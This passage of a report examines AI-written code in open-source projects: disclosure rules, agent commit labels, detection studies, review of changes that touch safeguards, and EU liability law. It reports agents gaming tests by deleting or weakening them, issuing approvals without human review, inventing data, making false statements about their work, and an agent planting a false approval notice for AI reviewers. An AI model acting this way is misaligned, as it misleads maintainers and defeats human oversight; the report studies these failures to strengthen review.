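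vLLM's rule on disclosure and line-by-line review resembles the kernel's original one. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, was stricter in early 2026. It refused pull requests that AI had mostly written and allowed AI only as an aid.

Neither vLLM's disclosure rule nor the kernel's depends on what the change does. A contributor must disclose that a model wrote a hundred lines of harmless tests, but doesn't have to disclose anything when changing `trust_remote_code` by hand. One participant in the Modular discussion wanted to treat changes differently by subject, keeping LLMs out of new features and performance-sensitive code. Nobody there proposed a similar rule for changes to safety defaults, though it would be easy to add. Unlike a disclosure rule, it wouldn't depend on the contributor's honesty, because the patch shows which settings it changes.

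### Does the human answer, or only take the blame?

All these policies except the outright bans are based on the idea that a person must answer for the code. The reasons are largely practical. Maintainers can ask a person what a line is for, and can refuse that person's patches if the answer turns out to be false. A model has no reputation to lose, and the session that produced the patch may no longer be available when someone has a question.

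Such arrangements can create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company that made it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, had to take over in a confusing situation. Much of the public account afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

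The kernel's policy gives full responsibility to the submitter and doesn't mention the company that trained the model, or an employer who expects staff to use it. It also assumes that a careful human can catch the model's errors. At the 2025 summit, kernel maintainer Jens Axboe described a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition. He had shown it to three human reviewers and none of them found the bug, although an AI reviewer did. One anecdote doesn't establish how often this happens, but a reversed condition can switch off a safeguard. It seems harsh to blame a submitter for missing such a bug in five hundred lines when three reviewers missed one in five.

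Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody is obliged to submit a patch. A contributor can take another week, send fifty lines instead of five hundred, or send nothing, whereas the pilots couldn't postpone their emergency. The kernel's guidelines tell people not to submit a change they can't defend. This is a good answer for volunteers, because they control whether they send code they can't judge and ask strangers to run it.

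It is a weaker answer for employees, and companies pay for much of the work on the kernel. When a manager expects several times last year's output, declining to submit may cost a developer the job. The employer then sets the pace and takes the benefit, while the developer's name goes on the sign-off. A fairer rule might ask the employer to answer too, but a project has no power over a company beyond refusing its patches. (Who must pay for the harm is a separate, legal question.)

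The kernel's policy doesn't say what "full responsibility" requires or how long it lasts. If it means guaranteeing that the code has no faults, hardly anyone could honestly accept it, with or without AI. But most people could accept a duty to explain the change, reply to bug reports and help with repairs, and Elish's objection would then be much weaker. At Modular, according to mzaks, outside contributors own a feature until it lands, and "after that we are off the hook". They may keep helping, but Modular's own staff have to maintain the code. mzaks gave the example of a short file from an earlier contribution, containing a single definition, that the maintainers had since needed to change several times.

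## Labelling the commits that AI agents write

The Linux kernel's Assisted-by rule relied on contributors to label AI-assisted work by hand, but apparently most didn't. Some coding agents label their own commits instead. GitHub's Copilot agent keeps one of the more complete records, but only when it runs on GitHub's servers. A developer can run an agent on a laptop without leaving any sign of it in the project's history.

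### What Copilot's agent records

Copilot's cloud agent works on a user's task in its own temporary environment. Each commit lists the agent as author and the person who set the task as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced in March 2026 that each commit message would link to the log of the session that produced the commit. The agent has also signed every commit since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*.

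If Karl had handed his hanging tests to this agent, the commit would look roughly like this:

```
Author: Copilot

Fix test timeout

Co-authored-by: Karl
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

The co-author line identifies the account that set the task. The signature is good evidence that Copilot's service made the commit and that nobody has since deleted Karl's name or the link. According to GitHub's *Manage and track agents*, the log shows the agent's "internal reasoning" and the tools it used to change and test the code. GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026) explains that the log also shows when the agent's firewall started, if the project uses one.

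With all this, an investigator could probably tell whether Karl asked the agent to turn off the confirmation step or only to stop the tests from hanging. Boyd's "Made with Cursor" label wouldn't show that. The record still wouldn't show whether Karl read the result. The term "co-author" also fits poorly for someone who may have typed one sentence.

Ines can also remove the link when she squashes the pull request, because squashing creates a new commit with a message she can edit. GitHub calls the link permanent, but doesn't state in the announcement how long it will keep the linked log.

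As a side effect, signing lets the agent work in projects that accept only signed commits, which it couldn't do before. A project that relied on that rule to keep the agent out needs a different rule.

### The same work under a developer's own name

Karl could instead run an agent on his laptop. The commit would carry his name, and if he signs commits automatically, his key would also sign the agent's work. GitHub would show a "Verified" commit by Karl. Unless the tool added a line to the message, nothing in the commit would reveal the agent or link to a log.

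The tool's settings determine whether it adds that line. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists examples. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users replace its credit line with any text. Cursor lets users and administrators turn theirs off. In the code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases, so a missing credit there may reflect only the version a developer had installed.

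The session transcript may survive on the laptop for a while, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. Leith (2026) lost some data that way while studying one AI-written program for *Between the Commits*. An investigator who arrives in the fifth month would find the transcript only if Karl had already changed that setting.

Since July 2026, some of GitHub's corporate customers have been able to collect prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot sessions in local editors and the command line, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). An administrator has to switch this on, and it covers only accounts that the company manages. Individuals can sync their session history from VS Code to GitHub, but they can also turn syncing off or exclude particular projects, according to VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*.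 Volunteers who contribute to an open-source library have no employer to require streaming or syncing.

The labels can be missing entirely, as they were in one university course. Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, searched 23,065 commits by students building interactive devices and found no co-author lines from coding agents. Yet in the 2025 class, 66% of active projects named AI tools in their documentation, and 42% credited a tool with a specific piece of work. The 66% figure probably overstates how many students used AI to write code, since the search terms included models that students had built into their devices. The 42% figure is firmer because the researchers read each matching sentence.

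### How much agent work carries a label

*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,237 pull requests from 48 GitHub projects for visible signs of AI, such as "generated with" lines, AI co-authors, agents' accounts and contributors' own disclosures. It found signs in 1,945 of them (8.4%), or 1,633 under a stricter test.

ClickHouse, a database, supplied about 2% of the sampled pull requests but nearly 18% of those labelled as showing signs of AI. Of its 497 sampled pull requests, 342 (68.8%) had such signs, often Claude Code's standard credit line. Without the project, the overall rate falls from 8.4% to 7.0%. ClickHouse's developers may use AI more than others do, or they may just leave the credit line in place, and the public record isn't enough to tell which. The researchers chose the 48 projects for variety, so 8.4% is not an estimate for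 open source as a whole.

A much larger count shows how far the answer depends on where one looks. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- commits from an agent's own account
- standard wording in a commit message
- a tool's name added to a developer's name, as in "(aider)"
- configuration files that a tool reads, such as `CLAUDE.md`

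In data up to late 2025 they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. A search for its account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Some tools were almost invisible in commits. Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 data, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any trace of the tool. (The cloud agent with its signed commits is a later product under the same name.)

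Counting pull requests gives a different ranking from counting commits:

| Tool | Labelled pull requests | Labelled commits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 814,522 | 843 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The pull requests come from another team's dataset, which ends in July 2025, so the two columns cover somewhat different periods, but that can't explain gaps this large. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gaps to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor mostly work through pull requests, and projects then squash each one into a single commit, which removes any mention of the agent. Claude Code usually commits directly. If a project squashes its pull requests, an investigator who has only its Git history may therefore find no trace of Codex in code that Codex wrote.

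*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to study code quality. It found traces of 29 AI tools in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and analysed 302,579 commits by the five most common tools. About 9% of these commits introduced at least one problem that automated code checkers could spot. The most common problem, with 41,374 instances, was code that catches every error, whatever its cause. Many of these instances are harmless, but an error handler like that could let a command run after its confirmation step had failed.

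Liu and colleagues couldn't say whether people do better, because they had no reliable set of human commits to compare with. An unlabelled commit may also be AI work. They could still trace faults back to particular tools, a kind of search that kernel developers gave up when they dropped their tag.

### Why the counts are too low, and sometimes too high

All three studies describe their figures as partial or lower bounds. The figures miss code from developers who turned the credit line off, used a tool that never adds one, or pasted a chatbot's answer into a file. They also miss code whose label was lost when commits were squashed.

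When commits carry no label, researchers can't reliably guess whether AI wrote them. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and over 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits were unlabelled, and nothing else in the public record shows who was right.

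The total of 850,157 may include some commits that Claude Code never touched. When Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand, their searches for standard wording were right 75% of the time in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. A search for "Claude" in authors' names also matched people called Claude. The total probably misses more commits than it wrongly includes, so it is probably still a lower bound.

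Liu and colleagues report better accuracy. They could check 99 of 100 randomly chosen labels against the same Git records that the labels came from, and all 99 were correct. This shows that their program reads labels properly, but it is much weaker evidence that the labels are true, because anyone can type a line crediting Claude, just as Karl could type Ines's name.

### Finding agent commits without labels

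If agents wrote in a recognisable way, projects would not need labels. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They took commits with known labels from five agents, removed the labels and other giveaways, and trained detectors to tell these commits from the rest. One detector used 32 measurements, including message length, the types of file changed, the size of the change and the style of the added code. Another used the individual words in the message and the code. They tested both on projects left out of the training data.

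Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, the word-based detector ranked the agent's as more likely to be agent-written 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal came from the commit message. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, against 10 for human commits in the same projects. With only the code, the figure fell to 71.6%. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits only with human commits of similar size and message length, it fell to 60%.

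A score of 85.9% sounds usable until one applies it to a real project, where most commits are human. In the test data, agents wrote 5.9% of commits. The word-based detector caught 49.7% of those, and 33.2% of the commits it flagged were really by agents. For a project with 10,000 commits, that works out as follows:

1. Agents wrote 590 commits and people wrote 9,410.
2. The detector catches 49.7% of the 590, or about 293, and misses 297.
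3. Those 293 are 33.2% of everything it flags, so it flags about 883 commits.
4. The other 590 flagged commits are by people.

The project would wrongly suspect about one human commit in sixteen, and two of every three accusations would be false. The result depends heavily on how much agent work there is. If the detector caught the same share of agent commits and wrongly flagged the same share of human ones, other projects of 10,000 commits would see this:

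| Share written by agents | Agent commits caught | Human commits wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 of 100 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 of 590 | 590 | 33% |
| 50% | 2,485 of 5,000 | 313 | 89% |

The detector would thus be least reliable in projects where agent commits are rare, such as those that have banned them. Checking only the most suspicious commits doesn't help much, since agents wrote just 31.6% of the top 1% by the measurement-based detector's score.

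These error rates may somewhat overstate how often the detectors are wrong. The researchers counted a commit as "human" if it had no recognised AI label, so some of the 590 false alarms could be undisclosed agent work. They plan to examine high-scoring "human" commits by hand. But the test was also easier than catching people who hide AI use, because its AI commits came from people who had left the labels on. Someone hiding AI use can avoid suspicion by shortening the commit message, while honest developers who explain their changes at length are more likely to be suspected.

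Detection was worse for agents that the detectors had never seen. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector ranked its commits above human ones 52.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. The measurement-based detector did so 70.2% of the time, but with its threshold set using the other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Results for Cursor and two other agents looked much better, at about 90%, but they rest on few commits, and humans had still written nearly all the flagged commits.

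Performance also drifted over time. A detector trained in June 2025 and left unchanged scored 83% on Copilot's commits from July 2025, 61% on those from May 2026 and 78% on those from August 2026, probably because Copilot's standard message wording became less common for a few months and then returned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, a stronger AI, scored 80.2% on a smaller sample when given 16 labelled examples, about the same as the simpler detectors.

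Horikawa and colleagues conclude that scores like these can help maintainers decide what to review first but can't establish who wrote a commit. They recommend that projects require disclosure and check for it automatically, and that toolmakers put the attribution in signed data that survives a squash. An automatic check can confirm that a contributor filled in the disclosure line, but not whether it is accurate. The line is hard to falsify only when the agent's own service makes a record, as Copilot's does, and contributors can avoid that by using another tool.

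### Can an agent explain what it did?

An investigator who has the session log can see both what the agent did and what it wrote about its actions, but the agent's account may be wrong. Earlier tests of Mythos 5 by the AI Security Institute showed that an agent's stated reasons can be excuses for carrying on. Leith's study is about how often an agent makes false statements during everyday programming.

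The program in the study, Extractor, recovers the format of data that Apple's software stores and sends. Claude wrote all 21,000 lines, the tests and the 210 commits in response to 678 user instructions. Leith split Claude's replies into statements and compared about 3,900 of them with the code, the test results and the later history. Two AI models from competing companies scored the statements, and a person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them.

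| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A single fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | 91.1% |
| Why something went wrong | 89.3% |
| A proposed fix | 79.4% |

(These are the figures from one of the two models. The other's were within two percentage points.)

The last row makes the agent look worse than it was because it counts proposals that the user simply decided against. Without those, 93.4% of the proposed fixes worked. Excluding all proposed fixes, between 21.6% and 23.0% of replies contained at least one error. An investigator reading a log of twenty replies should therefore expect four or five to contain something false.

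Some of the errors contradicted evidence that the agent had just produced. It wrote that four small functions ran "millions of times", half a minute after it had counted fewer than 300,000 calls to the busiest one. In another session, the user couldn't find a file that the agent had mentioned. The agent said the file was in its separate environment, then ran the user's command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed without a warning.

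Commits also give an incomplete picture. Leith found 105 occasions where the agent had written code and the transcript showed the test results. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests exposed a real mistake, which the agent fixed before committing. Four mistakes were in the program itself, eight were in the tests, and three were tests the agent had forgotten to update after a correct change. None of this is visible in the Git history. That matters for a safeguard, because an agent that breaks a confirmation step twice before getting it right leaves the same commit as one that gets it right the first time.

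This is one project with one user and one company's models. Human developers also misremember why they changed a line, particularly months later, but there is no comparable figure for them. Leith examined what the agent told its user, so the error rate for commit messages could differ.

Still, the agent's weakest explanations were about causes, which is where an investigator most needs help. The commands, edits and test output are better evidence, because software recorded them as they happened. In Karl's case, the log would contain the edit to `ask_before_running` and the test run that followed it. An investigator could restore the old line, run the tests again and see them hang, without relying on what the agent wrote about a timeout.

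## Reviewing changes that affect safeguards

A session log helps an investigator after the harm is done, while review happens before the merge, when somebody can still refuse the change. Idaho National Laboratory, a US centre for nuclear research, has tried to do both well. Its researchers let coding agents work on a program that follows nuclear quality rules and published what went wrong.

### An author, a verifier and a log

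The program, TMAP8, is open source. It simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. It follows NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard with around 150 software requirements, although fusion programs don't have to. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, describe their rules for agents:

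- The person directing the agent is the author and answers for the change, however much of the code the agent produced.
- A different human must verify the change. An AI reviewer can't fill this role.
- Each commit states how AI was involved and links to an explanation of the change's purpose and design.
- The session log goes into the repository.
- Every change must pass the full set of tests.

The second rule depends on the first. NQA-1 requires verification by someone other than the originator. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who typed the request could verify the result without anyone else having to look at it. GitHub closes the same loophole by stopping whoever assigned a task to Copilot from approving the pull request.

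The researchers tried the rules on two tasks that compared simulations with published experiments. In the first, Claude Code had to reproduce a published model of tritium release from an irradiated ceramic. It left out a term for the tritium that escapes as radiation damage heals, repeating an ambiguity in the original publication. The code looked plausible, and human review and further testing exposed the mistake, which the automated checks alone had missed. In the second task, OpenAI's Codex had to build a model where none existed. When the researchers asked it to read data points off a published graph, it invented some of them without indicating any uncertainty, so a person had to redo the work by hand.

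The agents saved time. A comparable task had once taken an experienced contributor four to five days, and this one took about six hours, though this was not a controlled comparison. But the second task alone produced about 70 commits for people to check. The requirement for "independent" review was also modest, since Yang submitted the first change and Simon merged it, and both are among the paper's authors.

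The logs were less useful in summary because AI-written summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making". Someone who read only the summaries could miss where the agent chose one approach over another. Bhave and colleagues suggest telling the agent to preserve its key decisions, but the agent would still choose which decisions count as key, so the full log is better evidence. To save space, Bhave and colleagues would keep full logs of recent work and "simplified or compressed" versions of older ones. Compressing old logs is harmless, but simplifying them could obscure the agent's decisions again, in the changes that people remember least.

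The agents also overlooked written instructions in long sessions, so the researchers recommend adding the log automatically with a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it records a commit. The hook is more reliable than an instruction, but an agent with command-line access could skip it, as human contributors can. A check on the project's server would catch this by rejecting any pull request without a log.

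### What Amazon did and did not require

News reports in March 2026 said Amazon had adopted a stricter rule, under which senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*, citing the Financial Times). Amazon's retail site had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop as its retail website*, also citing the Financial Times). Amazon told Rogelberg that senior engineers don't have to sign off these changes, and said in a post on its own site that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false.

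The two sides also disagree about the cause. The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, and only the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. In its post, Amazon attributes none of the incidents to AI-written code. In the one incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Reports agree more about a temporary measure. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a 90-day programme for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes senior vice president Dave Treadwell as writing that the programme would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the business.

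In a separate incident in December 2025, an AWS tool for tracking cloud costs failed in one region. The Financial Times blamed AI, while Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions. Amazon itself has confirmed that it afterwards began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have applied to it, but a rule for changes to listed systems would have, provided the affected system was on the list. An open-source project could similarly require more review for any change that affects a safeguard, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

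### Owners for files and tests for behaviour

Hosting services give projects several ways to do this. The basic one is a protected branch, which accepts a change only if it meets conditions the project has set, such as passing tests and receiving a minimum number of approvals. Bhave and colleagues consider protected branches a requirement for any project that uses agents, because they can stop an agent from merging its own work.

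A project can also name required owners for particular files. On GitHub, it lists them in a file called CODEOWNERS. For Karl and Ines's invented library, `askfirst`, the file might contain:

```
/askfirst/defaults.py    @ines @noor
/tests/safeguards/       @ines @noor
/.github/                @ines @noor
```

If the branch rules enforce this list, Karl can't get a change to `defaults.py` merged until Ines or Noor approves it. If Ines writes the change herself, Noor has to approve it. The last line protects the list itself, along with the project's automated workflows. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, also recommends owners for the files that instruct coding agents, since one edit there can affect everything an agent writes afterwards.

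The ownership rule works if Karl edits the default directly. Ines gets a request to review a file that she knows matters, and she may ask why a timeout fix needs it. But suppose that Karl leaves `defaults.py` alone and changes the code that runs commands in batches:

```
- run(command, ask=settings.ask_before_running)
+ run(command, ask=False)
```

`batch.py` has no designated owner, so any maintainer can approve this change. The default is still True, but batches run without confirmation. Similarly, two vLLM files loaded remote code regardless of the user's setting.

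A test that reads the default wouldn't notice either, because the value hasn't changed. The project needs a test of what the library does:

```
def test_refused_command_does_not_run():
    session = start_session(user_answers="no")
    session.run_batch(["touch marker.txt"])
    assert not exists("marker.txt")
```

The test starts the library with its normal settings, simulates a user who always answers no, and requests a command that creates a file. If the file exists afterwards, the command ran without permission. The simulated user would also have stopped Karl's tests from hanging.

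| Karl's change | Must an owner approve? | Test of the value | Test of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the default in `defaults.py` | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Overrides it in `batch.py` | No | Passes | Fails |
| Overrides it in code that the tests never run | No | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows the main limit of behaviour tests. A test for vLLM would refuse remote code, then load a harmless model whose code leaves a marker file if it runs. A test with one popular model would have missed the flaw, which affected only two model types. The project would have to repeat the test for every model type it supports and add a test for each new type somebody contributes.

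Contributors can also change the tests. OWASP warns that agents make a failing project pass by deleting tests, weakening them or rewriting them to expect the faulty behaviour. That is why the tests in the example have owners. OWASP also says that reviewers who focus on the requested change miss edits elsewhere. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures.

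Two-person approval is meant to catch what one reviewer misses, but an approval from a person's account may not mean that the person looked at the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, searched the transcripts of coding agents and found agents issuing approval and merge commands. A transcript shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that it should. Two engineers who let their agents handle approvals could satisfy the rule without either of them reading the change. LiteLLM's attacker satisfied a similar rule with two stolen accounts.

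Openly automated approval seems to be rare. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an automated approver in only 54 merged pull requests, 0.24% of those it studied. In 33 of them, a human finished reviewing before a bot merged the changes. The other 21 had no recorded review, though a person may have set up the project to merge automatically once the tests passed. The count would not include agents that used a human's account, as happened at the startup.

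### How closely people review agents' work

Reviewers appear to treat agents' security work with caution. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by five coding agents, mostly from 2025, and compared them with agents' other work and with human pull requests from some of the same projects. These are the shares of closed pull requests that projects merged:

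| Author | Security-related | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% |

Agents' security changes also stayed open longer, for a median of almost four hours, compared with about seven minutes for their other changes. But much of this caution has to do with the size of the pull request. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, projects merged about 86% of the security-related ones and 84% of the others, and both kinds closed within minutes. Only pull requests with longer descriptions showed a gap in merge rates, of about seven percentage points.

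This isn't reassuring for safety defaults, because a contributor can switch one off by changing one line, under a three-word title. Many safety defaults are also configuration settings, and changes to configuration and compliance closed fastest of the four types of security work. Their median was 52 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for new security features. Time to close is only a rough measure of scrutiny, since a pull request can wait three days and then get one minute of attention. Siddiq and colleagues identified security work by searching titles and descriptions for security terms, then checking the results by hand. They would probably have counted a change that switched off a safety default under the title "Fix test timeout" as other work, which had a median of seven minutes.

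Longer review might not help much if reviewers can't tell good changes from bad ones. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran a security scanner on 675 pull requests drawn from the same collection. It flagged new weaknesses in 104 of them (15.4%). Adding up the figures for the five agents gives this breakdown:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new weakness |
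|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (24%) |

Projects thus merged changes the scanner flagged about as readily as those it didn't. Scanners raise false alarms, though, and more than a third of the individual findings were inefficient text-matching patterns, which can slow a program down but rarely let an attacker in. Rabbi and colleagues also didn't scan human pull requests for comparison. Still, projects could have run this free, automatic check before anyone approved the 51. It would not have flagged Karl's line, because changing True to False is ordinary code.

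Human authors often face less review than agents do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of changes meant to make software faster, compared agents' pull requests with human ones in the same projects. When nobody else had approved the change, projects merged 61% of the human pull requests, usually by the author's own action, and 12% of the agents'. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, a deletion that stalled under a bot's account went through when submitted from a human's. An agent that works through a developer's account may therefore receive less review.

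*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined pull requests that changed server and network configuration files and were made with undisclosed AI agents. Projects merged 87.4% of these pull requests and 78.9% of human ones, even though the agents' were typically four times as long. But within the same project, the agents' pull requests were four percentage points less likely to be merged. Their overall merge rate was higher probably because people tend to use undisclosed agents in projects that merge nearly everything.

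### When the reviewers are agents too

AI reviewers could relieve tired humans, and one caught the reversed condition in Jens Axboe's kernel patch. But a team of agents can miss dangers that a single agent would have caught. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, on the same tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where a missed case is fatal and each treatment is expensive. No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target, so the agents had to choose between them.

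With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models the gap was about 35 points, and with the two weakest it was five points or less. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

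Srinivasan and colleagues then tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review the code. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The best results came when one coder was the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Having a safety lead without the written requirements helped less consistently.

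The reason seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Together these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker on the news task, and the experiments used only Claude models on artificial problems. But psychologists first described this effect in people, so human maintainers may well show it too.

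I think the most useful lesson for a software project is to assign an owner to the safeguard as well as to the file that defines it. An owner of `defaults.py` has no reason to look at `batch.py`. If Noor is responsible for the confirmation step wherever it occurs, she has a reason to test it before each release, and Ines knows whom to ask about an odd change.

AI reviewers are still worth having as an extra check, but their approvals shouldn't count towards the required number, partly because a pull request can contain text written to mislead them. OWASP warns about this, and the agent behind miraholt31 left a false approval notice for other AI agents to read.

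### When there is no second reviewer

Amazon can order an employee to review a change, but a volunteer project may have nobody to ask. Lasse Collin maintained xz alone for years, and requiring a second approval for every change would have stopped his work or led him to ignore the rule. Better-staffed projects also struggle to get changes reviewed. At Airbyte, a company that makes data-transfer software, *Merged, Not Measured* found that someone other than the author had approved only 17 of 162 pull requests from humans, and that authors had merged 136 of the rest themselves.

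The objection is convincing against requiring a second review for every change, but much less so against requiring one only for changes that affect safeguards. Suppose `askfirst` merges 400 changes a year, six of which affect the confirmation step. At half an hour each, second reviews would take 200 hours for all the changes but only three for those six. The ownership list and the behaviour tests can identify most of the six automatically. A narrow rule is also more likely to last. LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals because they got in the way of frequent fixes, but few projects need to weaken a safeguard every week.

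A company that depends on the library could supply the three hours by lending an engineer, who would have a direct interest in the safeguard. But GitHub counts approvals only from people with write access to the project, so each extra reviewer adds an account that someone could steal, or a person who could insert a backdoor, as Jia Tan did in XZ Utils.

A maintainer who works alone can use a waiting period instead. Ines could announce any change that weakens a protection, with a plain title such as "Stop asking before running commands", and leave it open for two weeks before merging it. This relies on someone reading the announcement, but that person could be an outsider like Demir. Urgent security fixes would seldom have to wait, because few of them require weakening a safeguard.

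## European law on who is liable for open-source components

Two European Union laws largely decide who must compensate someone when software deletes their files. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for digital products, and authorities can fine companies that neglect those duties. The new Product Liability Directive, officially *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), determines who must pay when a defective product harms someone. The Act applies directly in every member state, but each state has to write the Directive into its own law.

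| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Under the Act, manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws under the Directive, which covers products placed on the market from that day |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's main duties, including security requirements, checks on components and the duties of open-source stewards |

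### What a manufacturer must do

Most of the Act's duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A company that sells a desktop assistant is therefore the manufacturer of the whole assistant, even if strangers wrote most of its code. The product can be free, as long as supplying it is part of a commercial activity. For example, a free app that collects personal data for advertising could qualify.

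From December 2027, the Act will require such a product to have a "secure by default configuration" and to protect the user's data and settings from changes the user hasn't authorised. An assistant that contained Karl's line and deleted files without asking would probably fail both requirements. But how they apply depends partly on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and the Act doesn't specify what a secure default is for an AI tool. Harmonised standards could supply such details, but the EU had not published any by mid-September, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), an article on the French free-software site LinuxFr. A manufacturer that breaks the requirements risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

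Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build in other people's components, including free software that nobody sells. The Act's introduction suggests four checks and expects one or more of them, depending on the risk. A company that checked `askfirst` after Karl's change would get these results:

| Check | Result for `askfirst` |
|---|---|
| Does it carry the CE mark, which declares conformity with EU rules? | No, because nobody sells it |
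| Does it get regular security updates? | Yes |
| Is it free of flaws listed in public databases? | Yes, until someone reports Karl's line |
| Does it pass additional security tests? | No, if a test refuses a command and checks that nothing runs |

Of the listed checks, only the tests would find the change. None of the checks covers who wrote or approved the code, or whether the package matches its source, so a company could complete the whole list without looking at provenance. I think testing is a reasonable minimum for a component that runs commands on people's computers.

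If the company finds the fault, it must fix its own product, report the fault to the project, and share any code it wrote for the repair. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. The list has to cover only top-level components, so a company that gets `askfirst` through another library may have no record of using it.

### Reporting since September 2026

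Manufacturers now have to report any flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, and any severe incident, such as one that can lead to malicious code running in the product. Reports go to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. These duties also cover products already on sale.

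LiteLLM's malicious October release came out less than six weeks after the duties began. Any manufacturer that had shipped that version in a product sold in the EU would presumably have had to report it. If the duties had applied in July 2025, AWS would probably have had 24 hours from learning of the planted prompt to warn the authorities. The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users, but doesn't say within how many hours. Karl's line is harder to classify. It isn't an exploited flaw, because there was no attacker, but the loss of users' important data might still make it a severe incident.

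OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that open-source projects have no new deadline yet. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, expects manufacturers that trace an exploited flaw to a project's code to contact its maintainers. The Act also lets anyone, including an outsider like Demir, report a flaw voluntarily, but the EU's reporting platform launched without that function.

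### Stewards and volunteers

The Act creates a separate role for organisations that support open-source projects without selling them. An open-source software steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. An individual can't be one. From December 2027 stewards must:

- document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws
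- cooperate with the authorities on request
- report exploited flaws if they are involved in the development, and severe incidents that affect the development systems they provide

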